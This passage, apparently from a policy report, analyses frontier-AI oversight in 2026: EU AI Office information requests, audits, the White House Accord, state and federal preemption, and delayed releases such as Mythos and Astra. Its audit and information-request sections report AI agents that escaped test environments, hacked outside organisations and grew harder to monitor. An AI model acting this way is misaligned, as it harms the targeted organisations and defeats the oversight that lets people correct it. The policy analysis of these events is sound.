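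The Cato Institute also makes a free-expression argument. People use AI models to write, learn and argue, and the First Amendment protects much of that activity. A president who disliked a company's politics could call its model dangerous because it seemed "too woke" or biased. Officials would find it harder to use safety as a pretext if they had to show a specific risk of mass death. Michael's remark about cooperation and the Pentagon's earlier dispute with Anthropic give this concern a basis in real events.

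But many of Cato's complaints are about procedure. It objects that the executive branch does not have to publish reasons, meet fixed criteria or offer an appeal. Its claim that a company therefore cannot turn to the courts goes too far, since Legion Legaltech sued over the June order. Congress could require reasons, criteria and a quick appeal without requiring proof that a catastrophe is imminent.

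A high threshold also has drawbacks. Under both American proposals, officials could not use the new power against a model expected to enable an attack that killed 40 people or did $900 million in damage. Officials may also lack convincing evidence until the first attack, which is too late if the weights are public. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for government authority to halt catastrophically risky models, and Lau and colleagues mention no requirement that the risk be imminent.

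The right standard probably depends on what officials want to stop and for how long. Wrongly delaying the publication of weights by two weeks sets the developer and its users back two weeks, while wrongly recalling a popular product disrupts the work of everyone who relies on it. A law could therefore allow a short delay before an irreversible step on weaker evidence and require much stronger evidence for a recall. The FRONTIER Act partly does this, since a provisional order needs only a preliminary determination. But the bill applies the same test of imminent catastrophe to delays and recalls, and it prevents judges from reviewing an order during the first weeks, when the evidence is likely to be weakest.

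## Audits, information requests and other checks on company claims

Anyone with the power to restrict a model needs evidence to justify doing so. Most of the evidence about a frontier model comes from the company that wants to release it. Outsiders can check that company's claims by reading its documents, auditing whether it followed its framework, repeating its tests, working inside the company, or hearing from its staff.

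### What each check can establish

Suppose our hypothetical developer promises in its framework that two outside teams will attack a new model's safeguards before release. It then reports in the model's system card that both teams did so and that its filter stops 99.9% of requests for help with cyberattacks.

Anyone who reads the two documents can see that they agree. If the card had mentioned only one team, a reader would easily have found a likely breach. The Midas Project built its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex this way, from OpenAI's own publications. But a reader can't tell whether the second team ever tested the model.

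In a compliance audit, an auditor compares what a company did with what it promised to do. Here, the auditor would ask for the contracts with both teams, the dates on which each had access, their reports, and the minutes of the meeting at which managers approved the release. These records could show that the developer kept its promise, but not that two teams were enough or that the filter works.

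To check the filter, an evaluator has to repeat the test, and how much the test can show depends heavily on the access the developer allows. Suppose the developer claims that the filter stops 99.9% of forbidden requests, but it stops only 99%. If the evaluator can make only 100 requests, the chance that none gets through is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and the evaluator would then have no grounds to dispute the card. With 1,000 requests, the evaluator should see about ten failures instead of the one expected from the developer's claim. Even then, the result applies only to the version of the model and filter that the developer provided.

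Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company. With enough access, they could see tests the developer ran but left out of its model card, the unreleased models its staff use, and the arguments employees made against a release. They might learn, for instance, that a reported score of 99.9% was the best of five results. But evaluators who work beside a team for months may come to share its assumptions, and the company may control what they can publish.

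An employee can tell a regulator which records to ask for. SB 53 protects some employees who do this. The EU has opened a whistleblower tool and a complaints tool, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Companies that build products on someone else's model have their own channel. But each employee sees only part of a company, and many will not risk their careers to report what they see.

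California relies heavily on such tips to enforce SB 53. ARI, an advocacy group, writes in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has "no systematic way to verify compliance", and expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. ARI opposed making SB 53 the national rule, so it had a reason to stress the law's weaknesses, but it is right that the law does not require an audit.

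### The AI Office's first information requests

Until August 2026, the EU depended on companies to volunteer access to their models. In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but Anthropic had not offered access to Mythos after four or five meetings, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Both companies briefed the Commission on their models' break-ins that summer before the public knew, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

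The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. That date comes from lawyer Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August, so 24 August is almost certainly right.

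The safety questions covered three subjects:

- how companies protect their models, including the physical infrastructure, against theft by people or by AI;
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

The AI Office also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. These companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

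Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, did not name the companies that received the safety questions. In August she told Euractiv that the Commission had sent them to some developers of the most advanced models but not to every provider, because it was already in close contact with some. In November she said that the questions had gone to all the main AI companies and that all had replied, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. The AI Office was still analysing the answers.

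The AI Office's questions are useful because companies can leave much of the requested information out of their public documents. Anthropic's summary of the Opus 5.5 system card, for example, did not name the outside testers.

In October, the press linked the requests to the summer's break-ins. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after the attacks. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) followed five days later. These may not have been new requests. Virkkunen said they dealt with security, external evaluation and monitoring, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. The August questions covered the same subjects.

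On 6 November the AI Office sent new questions to OpenAI and Anthropic only, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which summarises an article in Rapporteur. The office asked how many incidents had occurred, what had happened in Europe, which models were responsible, and how the companies had changed their practices since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

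The question about monitoring matters for release decisions, such as OpenAI's decision to release Astra even though the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. If a developer's case for a release relies on monitoring to catch bad behaviour, and monitoring gets worse, the developer has to find another safeguard or accept more risk. The AI Office can now ask the company which it did.

#### What the answers can tell the AI Office

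A company's answers to an information request will still be its own account, but it has more reason to be careful with them than with a blog post. A formal request must state its legal basis, the information required and a deadline, according to Mondaq, and a company can be fined for ignoring it or for giving an incomplete or misleading answer. Officials can also compare different companies' answers to the same questions, which is difficult with system cards.

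A company can't report incidents it doesn't know about. Virkkunen said that companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still had no complete picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A developer could therefore honestly report four incidents when there had been six. To find the other two, someone would have to search the logs or ask the organisations the agents attacked.

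The companies could also argue that some questions about unreleased models go too far. The AI Office may ask for what it needs to check compliance with the Act's duties for general-purpose models, but it is unsettled how far those duties cover a model still in testing. Both companies still have good reason to answer, because they want to keep selling in Europe.

#### The next steps

If a company does not answer an information request, the Commission can repeat the request and then fine the company, Euractiv reports. If the answers are not good enough, the AI Office can run its own evaluation of the model, and the Commission can then request safeguards or a restriction. Virkkunen told reporters that information requests always come first but that the Commission could also open investigations.

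By early December, the Commission had not announced any of these later steps. The requests had not delayed releases, because an information request does not suspend a model. OpenAI released Astra ten days after the first round of requests, while the AI Office was waiting for answers, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 three days after the second.

Some campaigners want the Commission to move faster. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, removal from the market and fines. They also argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, so the EU should be able to verify claims about compute and test results itself. The second proposal would probably improve release decisions more,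 because without people who can repeat a test, the AI Office could open an investigation and still have to trust the company's figures.

### Audit laws, bills and pledges

In the United States, lawmakers and companies have turned more to private auditors. The firmest rule is Illinois's SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028. Our hypothetical developer could still train its model, sell it and publish the weights in 2027, before the requirement takes effect.

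| Measure | Form | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed law | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| California, AB 1405 | Bill introduced in 2025 | A public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct |
| California, SB 813 | Bill introduced in 2025 | Voluntary certification of models by private bodies that the Attorney General approves |
| FRONTIER Act | Pending federal bill | Annual compliance audits for large developers; assessments by licensed organisations for the largest |
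| White House Accord | Voluntary commitment | An outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the findings |
| Embedded evaluators | Pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI | Outside evaluators working inside the company |

As introduced, California's AB 1405 and SB 813 would not have required developers to undergo audits. AB 1405 dealt with the auditors themselves. SB 813 would have given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits over injuries or property damage. That might have attracted many companies, but it would also have given them a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. The scheme would therefore have depended on whether the Attorney General was willing to withdraw approval from a certifier that certified every applicant.

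#### One accord with two names

The "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" are the same document. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reports that the second name is the title on the document. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* also uses that title, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* uses the other.

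Each signatory company commits to four layers of control. It monitors its models during training and deployment, including for unintended hacking of other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that it may later make sense to turn these steps into law.

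The auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do. If a developer designs a monitor to examine 1% of its model's conversations, and the monitor does so, the auditor can report that it operates as intended, even if 1% is far too little to catch an attacker. Such an audit can expose a broken control, which is useful after a summer in which agents escaped test environments meant to contain them, but it doesn't necessarily show whether the company should have released the model.

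The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Infosecurity Magazine notes, and Trump called it morally binding. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that leaves other questions unanswered. One is what happens if a company ignores an auditor's findings. The board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes the problem, but the four layers give no one outside the company a role if the committee fails. Consumer law might apply if the company falsely told its customers it had passed an audit.

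#### Embedded evaluators

Earlier in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had used his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" to propose embedded third-party evaluators. Anthropic committed to admitting them regardless of what other companies did, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

Embedded evaluation could become the most informative of the voluntary checks, because an evaluator inside the company may learn about a problem while there is still time to delay a release. Neither company's pledge gives an evaluator the power to stop a release. An evaluator who can read internal test results, attend release meetings and publish a dissent would still put real pressure on a company, but one who sees only selected material and needs permission to publish would add little to an ordinary testing contract.

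### What an auditor would measure against

Financial auditors check a company's accounts against accounting rules that the company did not write. Frontier AI has no agreed equivalent of those rules, so an auditor may have to assess a developer mainly against the developer's own framework.

An audit of whether a developer follows its own safety framework may establish little. In a December 2025 study, Stelling and colleagues found that every framework they scored did badly on stating a tolerable level of risk. If a developer has promised only to keep risk "acceptable", an auditor can confirm that its executives discussed the risk and called it acceptable, but has no limit to compare the risk with, so it would be hard for the developer to fail the audit.

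The scores would probably be different today, though not always higher. Anthropic might lose points for turning some of its commitments into recommendations to the whole industry, and gain some for publishing regular Risk Reports and letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews. Google DeepMind's new tracked levels should raise its score slightly. OpenAI's score would depend on whether the graders read the more precise Preparedness Framework or the broader Governance Framework.

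The EU's Code should bring the largest improvement, because signatories have to define measurable risk tiers, and the frameworks lacked measurable conditions. But outside graders might not see the improvement, since signatories give their full frameworks to the AI Office and can withhold parts from the public. Modest changes in scores, up or down, therefore seem more likely than a large rise. A higher score would also be weak evidence of safer releases, because a company can rewrite a document in a week.

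Frontier auditors also lack a common way to state how thoroughly they looked. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper published in January 2026, proposes one. The paper defines auditing as a third party's rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. Under this definition, reading a system card or testing a model through its public API is not enough to count as an audit.

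The paper ranks audits by four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4. The lowest level covers audits of a system over a limited period. At the highest, the auditor continuously verifies the company's claims in ways that resist deception.

At the low end, an auditor of our hypothetical developer might spend a few weeks testing the filter and reading the two outside teams' records, and would assume the records are genuine. Near the top, the auditor would keep checking between releases and look for evidence the developer could not easily fake, such as by comparing the developer's account of its tests with usage logs from the company that rents it the chips. If the logs showed five test runs and the developer had reported one, the auditor would know to ask about the other four.

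A scale like this would help buyers and regulators, because "independently audited" can now mean almost anything. But the scale measures confidence in an audit's findings, so a company could still pass the most demanding audit of a very weak framework. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, even the best current third-party assessments lack features standard in more established industries, such as independent auditors who draw extensively on non-public information. Most companies are therefore far from the top of the scale.

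### Who is fit to audit

The most familiar objection to private audits is that the company chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who blocks a profitable release may not be hired again. Financial auditing has the same problem, which contributed to the 2002 collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that had approved the misleading accounts of the energy company Enron. The US Congress responded by creating a public board to inspect auditors of listed companies and making the companies' independent directors responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing those auditors.

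Under the White House Accord, auditors also report to an independent board committee, but no equivalent of the public board is assigned to inspect the auditors. A company could therefore technically comply with the accord even with a lenient auditor and a committee that asks few questions.

The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, describes a proposed system for scoring evaluators, which the AI Office presented to experts from 19 organisations on 15 July. Evaluators would get scores for their qualifications and their independence, and they should be free of the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants suggested clarifications and asked about the criteria for financial independence. Those criteria matter because a firm that earns most of its income from one developer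 is hardly free of that developer's influence, even if the contract is proper.

A stricter solution would have a public body assign the auditors and pay them from a levy on developers. Developers could then no longer withhold contracts from auditors. But the body would need enough expertise to choose well, and developers would object to letting in auditors they had not vetted.

#### Too few people

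There may also be too few qualified auditors. A good one needs to understand both AI evaluation and the relevant field, such as virology or cybersecurity, and frontier developers hire the same people. These people change employers easily. According to the list of contributors in the Carnegie Endowment's report on California's law, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, Dean Ball, an adviser, has joined OpenAI, and Michael Chen now works for California's Office of Emergency Services. These moves don't make their work on the report unsound, but a state that wants auditors without ties to the industry will have few to choose from.

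Governments can draw on academics for some of this work. The EU has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser to the AI Office, and has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Panel members can advise officials and warn them about a model, but regular audits of every major release would need many more people working full time.

A shortage of qualified auditors can also weaken audits, even if everyone acts in good faith. If Illinois requires audits in 2028 and only a few firms can do them, those firms may have to rush, or less capable ones will do some of the work. Auditors can use the years before 2028 to recruit and train staff, and they will do so more readily if they know what standard they will be working to.

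#### Secrecy

Serious auditors need access to material that thieves and competitors also want. When the Commission was discussing access to frontier models in May, a journalist asked how it would keep them secure, and its spokesperson promised only to take the necessary precautions. Poor security is a fair reason for a company to refuse an auditor, but a developer with something to hide can also cite it.

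If an auditor publishes the exact prompts that defeated a filter, attackers can use them. But if the board keeps the whole report private, customers and governments learn only that an audit took place. The auditor could instead publish what it examined, what access it had, what it concluded and whether the company fixed the faults, and keep the prompts confidential. Governments and seven companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, supported a similar approach at a remote meeting that French president Emmanuel Macron convened on 9 November. Non-sensitive evaluation results would go into a public directory, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The French presidency's statement included no timetable or sanctions.

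#### Carnegie's remedies

In the Carnegie report, Singer and colleagues treat verification under SB 53 as unfinished. They want California to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", meaning the people and institutions able to check developers' claims. They also want the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and to prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research.

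Better incident reports would bring the quickest improvement, because the state already receives these reports and could use them to decide which companies to examine first. Training auditors will take years. Automated research makes that delay more serious, since an annual audit would come too late for a developer whose systems were building their own successors within months. Such a developer would need continuous checks, as at the top of the AAL scale, or evaluators already inside the company.

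## One release under several governments' rules

A developer usually launches a frontier model in many places at once. When our hypothetical developer gives its first partners access on 1 March 2027, it must report to the AI Office and publish a transparency report for California. New York's amended RAISE Act will also apply by then. The developer could hold the model back in one market, but to launch everywhere at once, it has to meet the strictest rule on each point. For example, it would plan to report serious incidents within New York's 72-hour deadline, which also meets California's usual 15-day deadline.

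Congress could replace the state rules through preemption, the principle that valid federal law overrides state law. Under floor preemption, Congress sets a minimum and states can demand more. Under ceiling preemption, states can't go beyond the federal rules. Suppose Congress gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and a state required reports within 24. The state could keep its rule under a floor but not under a ceiling.

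Deemed compliance leaves both laws in force but lets a company satisfy one by obeying the other. SB 53 allows this only for incident reports. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal reporting rule that is about as strict as the state's, or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the designated rule counts as complying with California's reporting requirement. If it then breaks the federal rule, it also violates SB 53.

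Signing the EU's Code of Practice gives a company an accepted way to show that it complies with the AI Act, but it doesn't override any law or count towards compliance in California. OpenAI uses one document for both the Code and California's SB 53, but the AI Office and California's Attorney General can each judge it under their own rules.

### Who signed the EU's Code

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. By 9 September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. A few small firms listed in April, such as Accexible, were no longer on the list. Most of the remaining companies matter little for frontier releases, because the safety chapter is relevant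 only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the Code's copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). It has therefore made the same safety commitments as OpenAI and Anthropic, but has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on copyright and transparency.

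Meta refused to sign the EU code of practice at all (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was not on the September list of signatories either. Both companies must still obey the AI Act if they place models on the EU market.

A company that has not signed the Code must report its safety measures to the AI Office and explain how they meet the Act's requirements. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the Code. Suppose our developer had not signed and had used only its own staff to test the model for cyberattacks. The Code calls for independent evaluators as well, so the developer would have to explain why its own tests were enough. The AI Office can therefore judge a company's measures against the Code even if the company refused to sign it.

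The Commission also says that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office knows less about how they work. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code. Bertuzzi reported that signatories were also expected to face smaller fines. These are good reasons to sign, but a signatory can withdraw at any time or decline to sign an updated version of the Code. It would still have to meet the Act's duties.

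The list of signatories was the same on 1 August 2026, the day before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, and five weeks later. A non-signatory still has to show the same things, but the Commission can now fine a company whose measures fall short of the Act.

### The campaign against state AI laws

The US dispute over preemption began with proposals that covered much more than frontier models. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use a large budget bill to block most state AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium. Another attempt, through the annual defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

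President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws in court. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband funds, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains.

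An executive order can't repeal a state law, as Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued within days of the order. EPIC objected again in July 2026, after the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC told the commission the agency had no authority to preempt state law.

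EPIC is right that the president needs a statute or a court ruling, but states can give in to pressure without either. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. EPIC said the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements.

Utah's frontier AI bill, HB 286, failed after the White House objected. The bill would have required developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. On 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter had no legal force. A Utah House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but the Senate did not pass it. Its Republican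 sponsor, Doug Fiefia, has since won a Senate seat from a sitting member of his own party and plans to reintroduce the bill.

The pressure had less effect on the states with the main frontier laws. California's law took effect as planned, and New York and Illinois completed theirs in 2026.

#### The three-year freeze

On 4 June 2026, seven weeks before they introduced the FRONTIER Act, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. Trahan's office said that the draft would preempt California's rule on publishing summaries of training data, and that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year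 preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft did not distinguish federalizing a law from preempting it.

The draft would have been difficult to apply to a release. According to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), it preserved state authority over activities at or after a model's deployment. California could have argued that its transparency report requirement survived because the report is due at deployment. California's rules on internal use would have been much harder to defend. The law firm DLA Piper concluded only that the draft "could" preempt the three frontier laws (*Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

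Software industry groups supported the draft, while unions, AI safety groups and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the freeze. The lawmakers warned that companies would use it in court to attack state laws. Some conservatives also disliked it. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

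Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the sponsors then split the draft into separate bills so that fewer committees would have to consider each one. The frontier safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act.

### From a ceiling to a floor

Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act, as the U.S. House of Representatives published it, would bar states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for third-party audits, incident reporting or disclosure about catastrophic risk. States could still protect minors, regulate their own purchases of AI systems, and pass general laws that don't target AI developers.

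This ceiling covers fewer subjects than the June freeze, but Section 9 has no end date. It also has no delayed start, while the bill gives large developers a year after enactment to publish a framework and arrange an audit. They could therefore go months with neither the state duties nor the federal ones that replace them.

On 19 November 2026, Trahan released a summary of her revised bill. The revision would change the clause to "floor preemption", which overrides state laws weaker than the bill but leaves more protective ones in force. By late November she had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast.

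#### What would survive

At the state level, SB 53 requires our developer to follow its own framework, and Illinois requires an annual independent audit from 2028. We assume the developer has spent more than $1 billion on AI over three years, which makes it a "large frontier developer" under the federal bill.

Under the ceiling, California could no longer make the developer publish a framework, because publishing is disclosure. California's requirement that the developer follow its framework would probably survive on the text alone, because Section 9 covers only disclosure in this area. A developer that skips a promised test breaks a rule about its conduct, even if it has disclosed everything accurately. But Rep. Lori Trahan's office wrote in July that the clause was aimed at SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws. The developer would cite this and argue that a duty to follow a framework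 makes little sense without the duty to publish one.

Illinois would have a weaker case, because the federal bill expressly covers audits of a developer's practices and its compliance with safety rules. Illinois might argue that its annual audit isn't a "new" obligation if the federal bill already requires one, but that argument would protect only requirements that federal law already imposes. If "new" meant laws passed after the federal bill, Illinois' existing law would stand, but the ban on enforcing state obligations and the sponsors' stated aim count against that reading.

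The outcome would change little for our developer. The federal bill also requires it to follow its framework and undergo an annual audit. The maximum federal penalty is $1 million per violation per day, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. State attorneys general who opt in could enforce the federal rules.

The ceiling could matter more to a company whose main business is not AI. For example, a carmaker with billions in revenue might spend $600 million on AI over three years and train a model with more than 10^26 operations. SB 53 would require it to follow a safety framework, but the federal bill would not, because that duty applies only at $1 billion in AI spending. If a court read the ceiling broadly, neither government could make the carmaker follow its framework under these laws.

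If federal law set only a floor, California could keep its duty for the carmaker. For our developer, it's less clear which law is more protective. Both would require the company to follow its framework, but the federal penalty is higher. A court would have to decide whether to compare whole laws or individual duties, and what to do when the two are equally strict. The Illinois audit would raise the same question.

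| State duty | Ceiling in the July bill | Floor in the November summary |
|---|---|---|
| California: publish a framework | Falls; a federal duty replaces it for developers above the federal threshold | Survives where it is more protective |
| California: follow the framework | Probably survives on the text, though the sponsors aimed the clause at SB 53 | Survives at least for developers outside the federal duty |
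| Illinois: annual independent audit | Probably falls; an annual federal audit replaces it | Survives where it is stricter than the federal audit |
| A future state rule that auditors must also judge whether safeguards are adequate | Falls | Survives if it goes beyond federal requirements |

The choice between a floor and a ceiling therefore matters most for what states do next. If Illinois found in 2029 that developers were passing audits with weak safeguards, it could tighten its rules under a floor but would have to wait for Congress or the Commerce Department to act under a ceiling.

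Section 9(b) would block milder state rules on disclosure, audits or incident reports but would not clearly block a state ban on releases that pose an unreasonable risk, like the one New York's legislature passed in 2025. Such a ban falls outside those three areas, though a developer could still argue that it conflicted with the rest of the federal scheme, in which the Secretary of Commerce decides when to stop a model, and a court might agree.

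### What the November election changes

In November 2026 Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. Their House majority is large enough to pass a bill like Trahan's revision without Republican votes. They also won six more governorships and full control of six more state governments. More states may now pass their own frontier AI laws, and a federal ceiling would then have more state laws to override.

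But Trump is still president and can veto a bill. If all members voted, an override would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, 31 more than the Democrats' confirmed seats. Most bills also need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. Democrats also disagree among themselves. Trahan co-wrote the original ceiling, and several of her colleagues rejected the June draft. Executive Order 14365 and the state laws remain in force.

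Supporters and opponents of preemption both doubt that Congress will pass a comprehensive AI law soon. At a panel on 1 December, Fiefia was not confident that it could do so within 12 months, and Butler did not expect it to, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), expected some federal movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be.

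### The case for one rulebook

CCIA argues that companies spend heavily on complying with differing state laws, and that this expense slows the spread of AI. Its chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035.

About $561 billion of this, or roughly 94%, is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI. The figure therefore depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises productivity. It also covers state AI laws in general, of which CCIA counted 131 enacted in 2025 alone. Only a handful of state laws deal with frontier safety, so even if the estimate is right, it is little help in working out the cost of SB 53.

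Schruers also said that inconsistent rules hurt smaller businesses most. That may be true of laws on chatbots or age verification, but the main requirements for frontier models in California and New York apply only to companies with large revenues, which can afford to track two reporting deadlines. The two laws are also very similar.

The industry has a better argument about future state laws. If twenty states each defined a safety incident or an adequate audit differently, developers could spend more time reconciling the rules than improving safeguards. Voters outside California also have no say in California rules that shape releases nationwide. Schruers said that preemption "for its own sake" was not the goal and that companies wanted a harmonised national approach. Strong federal minimum standards might achieve much of that harmonisation if most states then saw no need to go further.

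### The case for state laws

Butler wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them in federal law. Congress would not need to set a ceiling on state rules to deal with conflicts between the two. If a developer could not obey both a state rule and a federal one, courts could already set the state rule aside under ordinary conflict preemption. EPIC's objections to the executive order don't settle whether Congress should set a ceiling, because Congress has a power to preempt state law that the president lacks.

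Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy" that can try out rules before Congress chooses among them. He also thinks a three-year freeze would be far too long given the pace of AI. States have moved faster than Congress so far, which supports his view. Three have enacted frontier laws, while none of the House bills had reached the floor by mid-September. New York and Illinois have also changed or added to California's approach, with faster incident reports and mandatory audits.

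But Fiefia also said the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and his own bill would have required safety plans from frontier developers. These positions are consistent if he sees state frontier laws as a stopgap until Congress acts. On that view, states have a stronger case for permanently keeping their own rules on fraud or children's safety than their own rules on releasing frontier models.

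In June and October 2026, Anthropic called for a law that would let officials block unsafe deployments, a position compatible with either side. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois do not give officials a comparable power, so Congress could create that power and leave those states' disclosure and audit rules in place.

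## What has delayed, limited or stopped releases so far

By early December 2026, no official was publicly known to have used SB 53 or the EU AI Act to stop the release of a frontier model, but developers had delayed, restricted or shelved several models that year.

Outsiders have trouble telling why a release was delayed because a company may have several reasons and announce the one that suits it. A company looks careful if it blames safety, and one that wants a law relaxed has an interest in blaming that law. The best evidence comes from rules the company wrote before the decision, statements that can be penalized if false, and regulators' own accounts.

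### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected partners, so that they could strengthen their defences before such models became widely available. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. A general release would have given attackers the same ability. The card was the company's first for a model it had not made generally available, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

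Anthropic stated in a footnote that its decision to impose the restriction "does not stem from" the requirements of its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The company had dropped cyber operations from that policy two months earlier, and it assessed under the policy that catastrophic risks remained low.

The footnote doesn't rule out that Anthropic's separate SB 53 framework, which does cover cyberattacks, played a role. But the Commission could not yet fine anyone under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and President Trump did not sign his order on government testing until June. Anthropic's leaders most likely decided against a general release because they thought it too dangerous, regardless of what their written policy allowed.

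Restricting Mythos probably cost Anthropic money. The company's staff began using an early version widely on 24 February, after a 24-hour alignment review that Anthropic had never required before. The public first got a comparable model 105 days later, on 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5 with added safeguards. Some of that delay would have happened anyway, since developers normally test a model for weeks before selling it. Amodei wrote in October that holding Mythos back had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

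### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework played a much clearer part in the delay of GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, expanded its tests, and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown. This may have been the first time a frontier developer committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the announcement.

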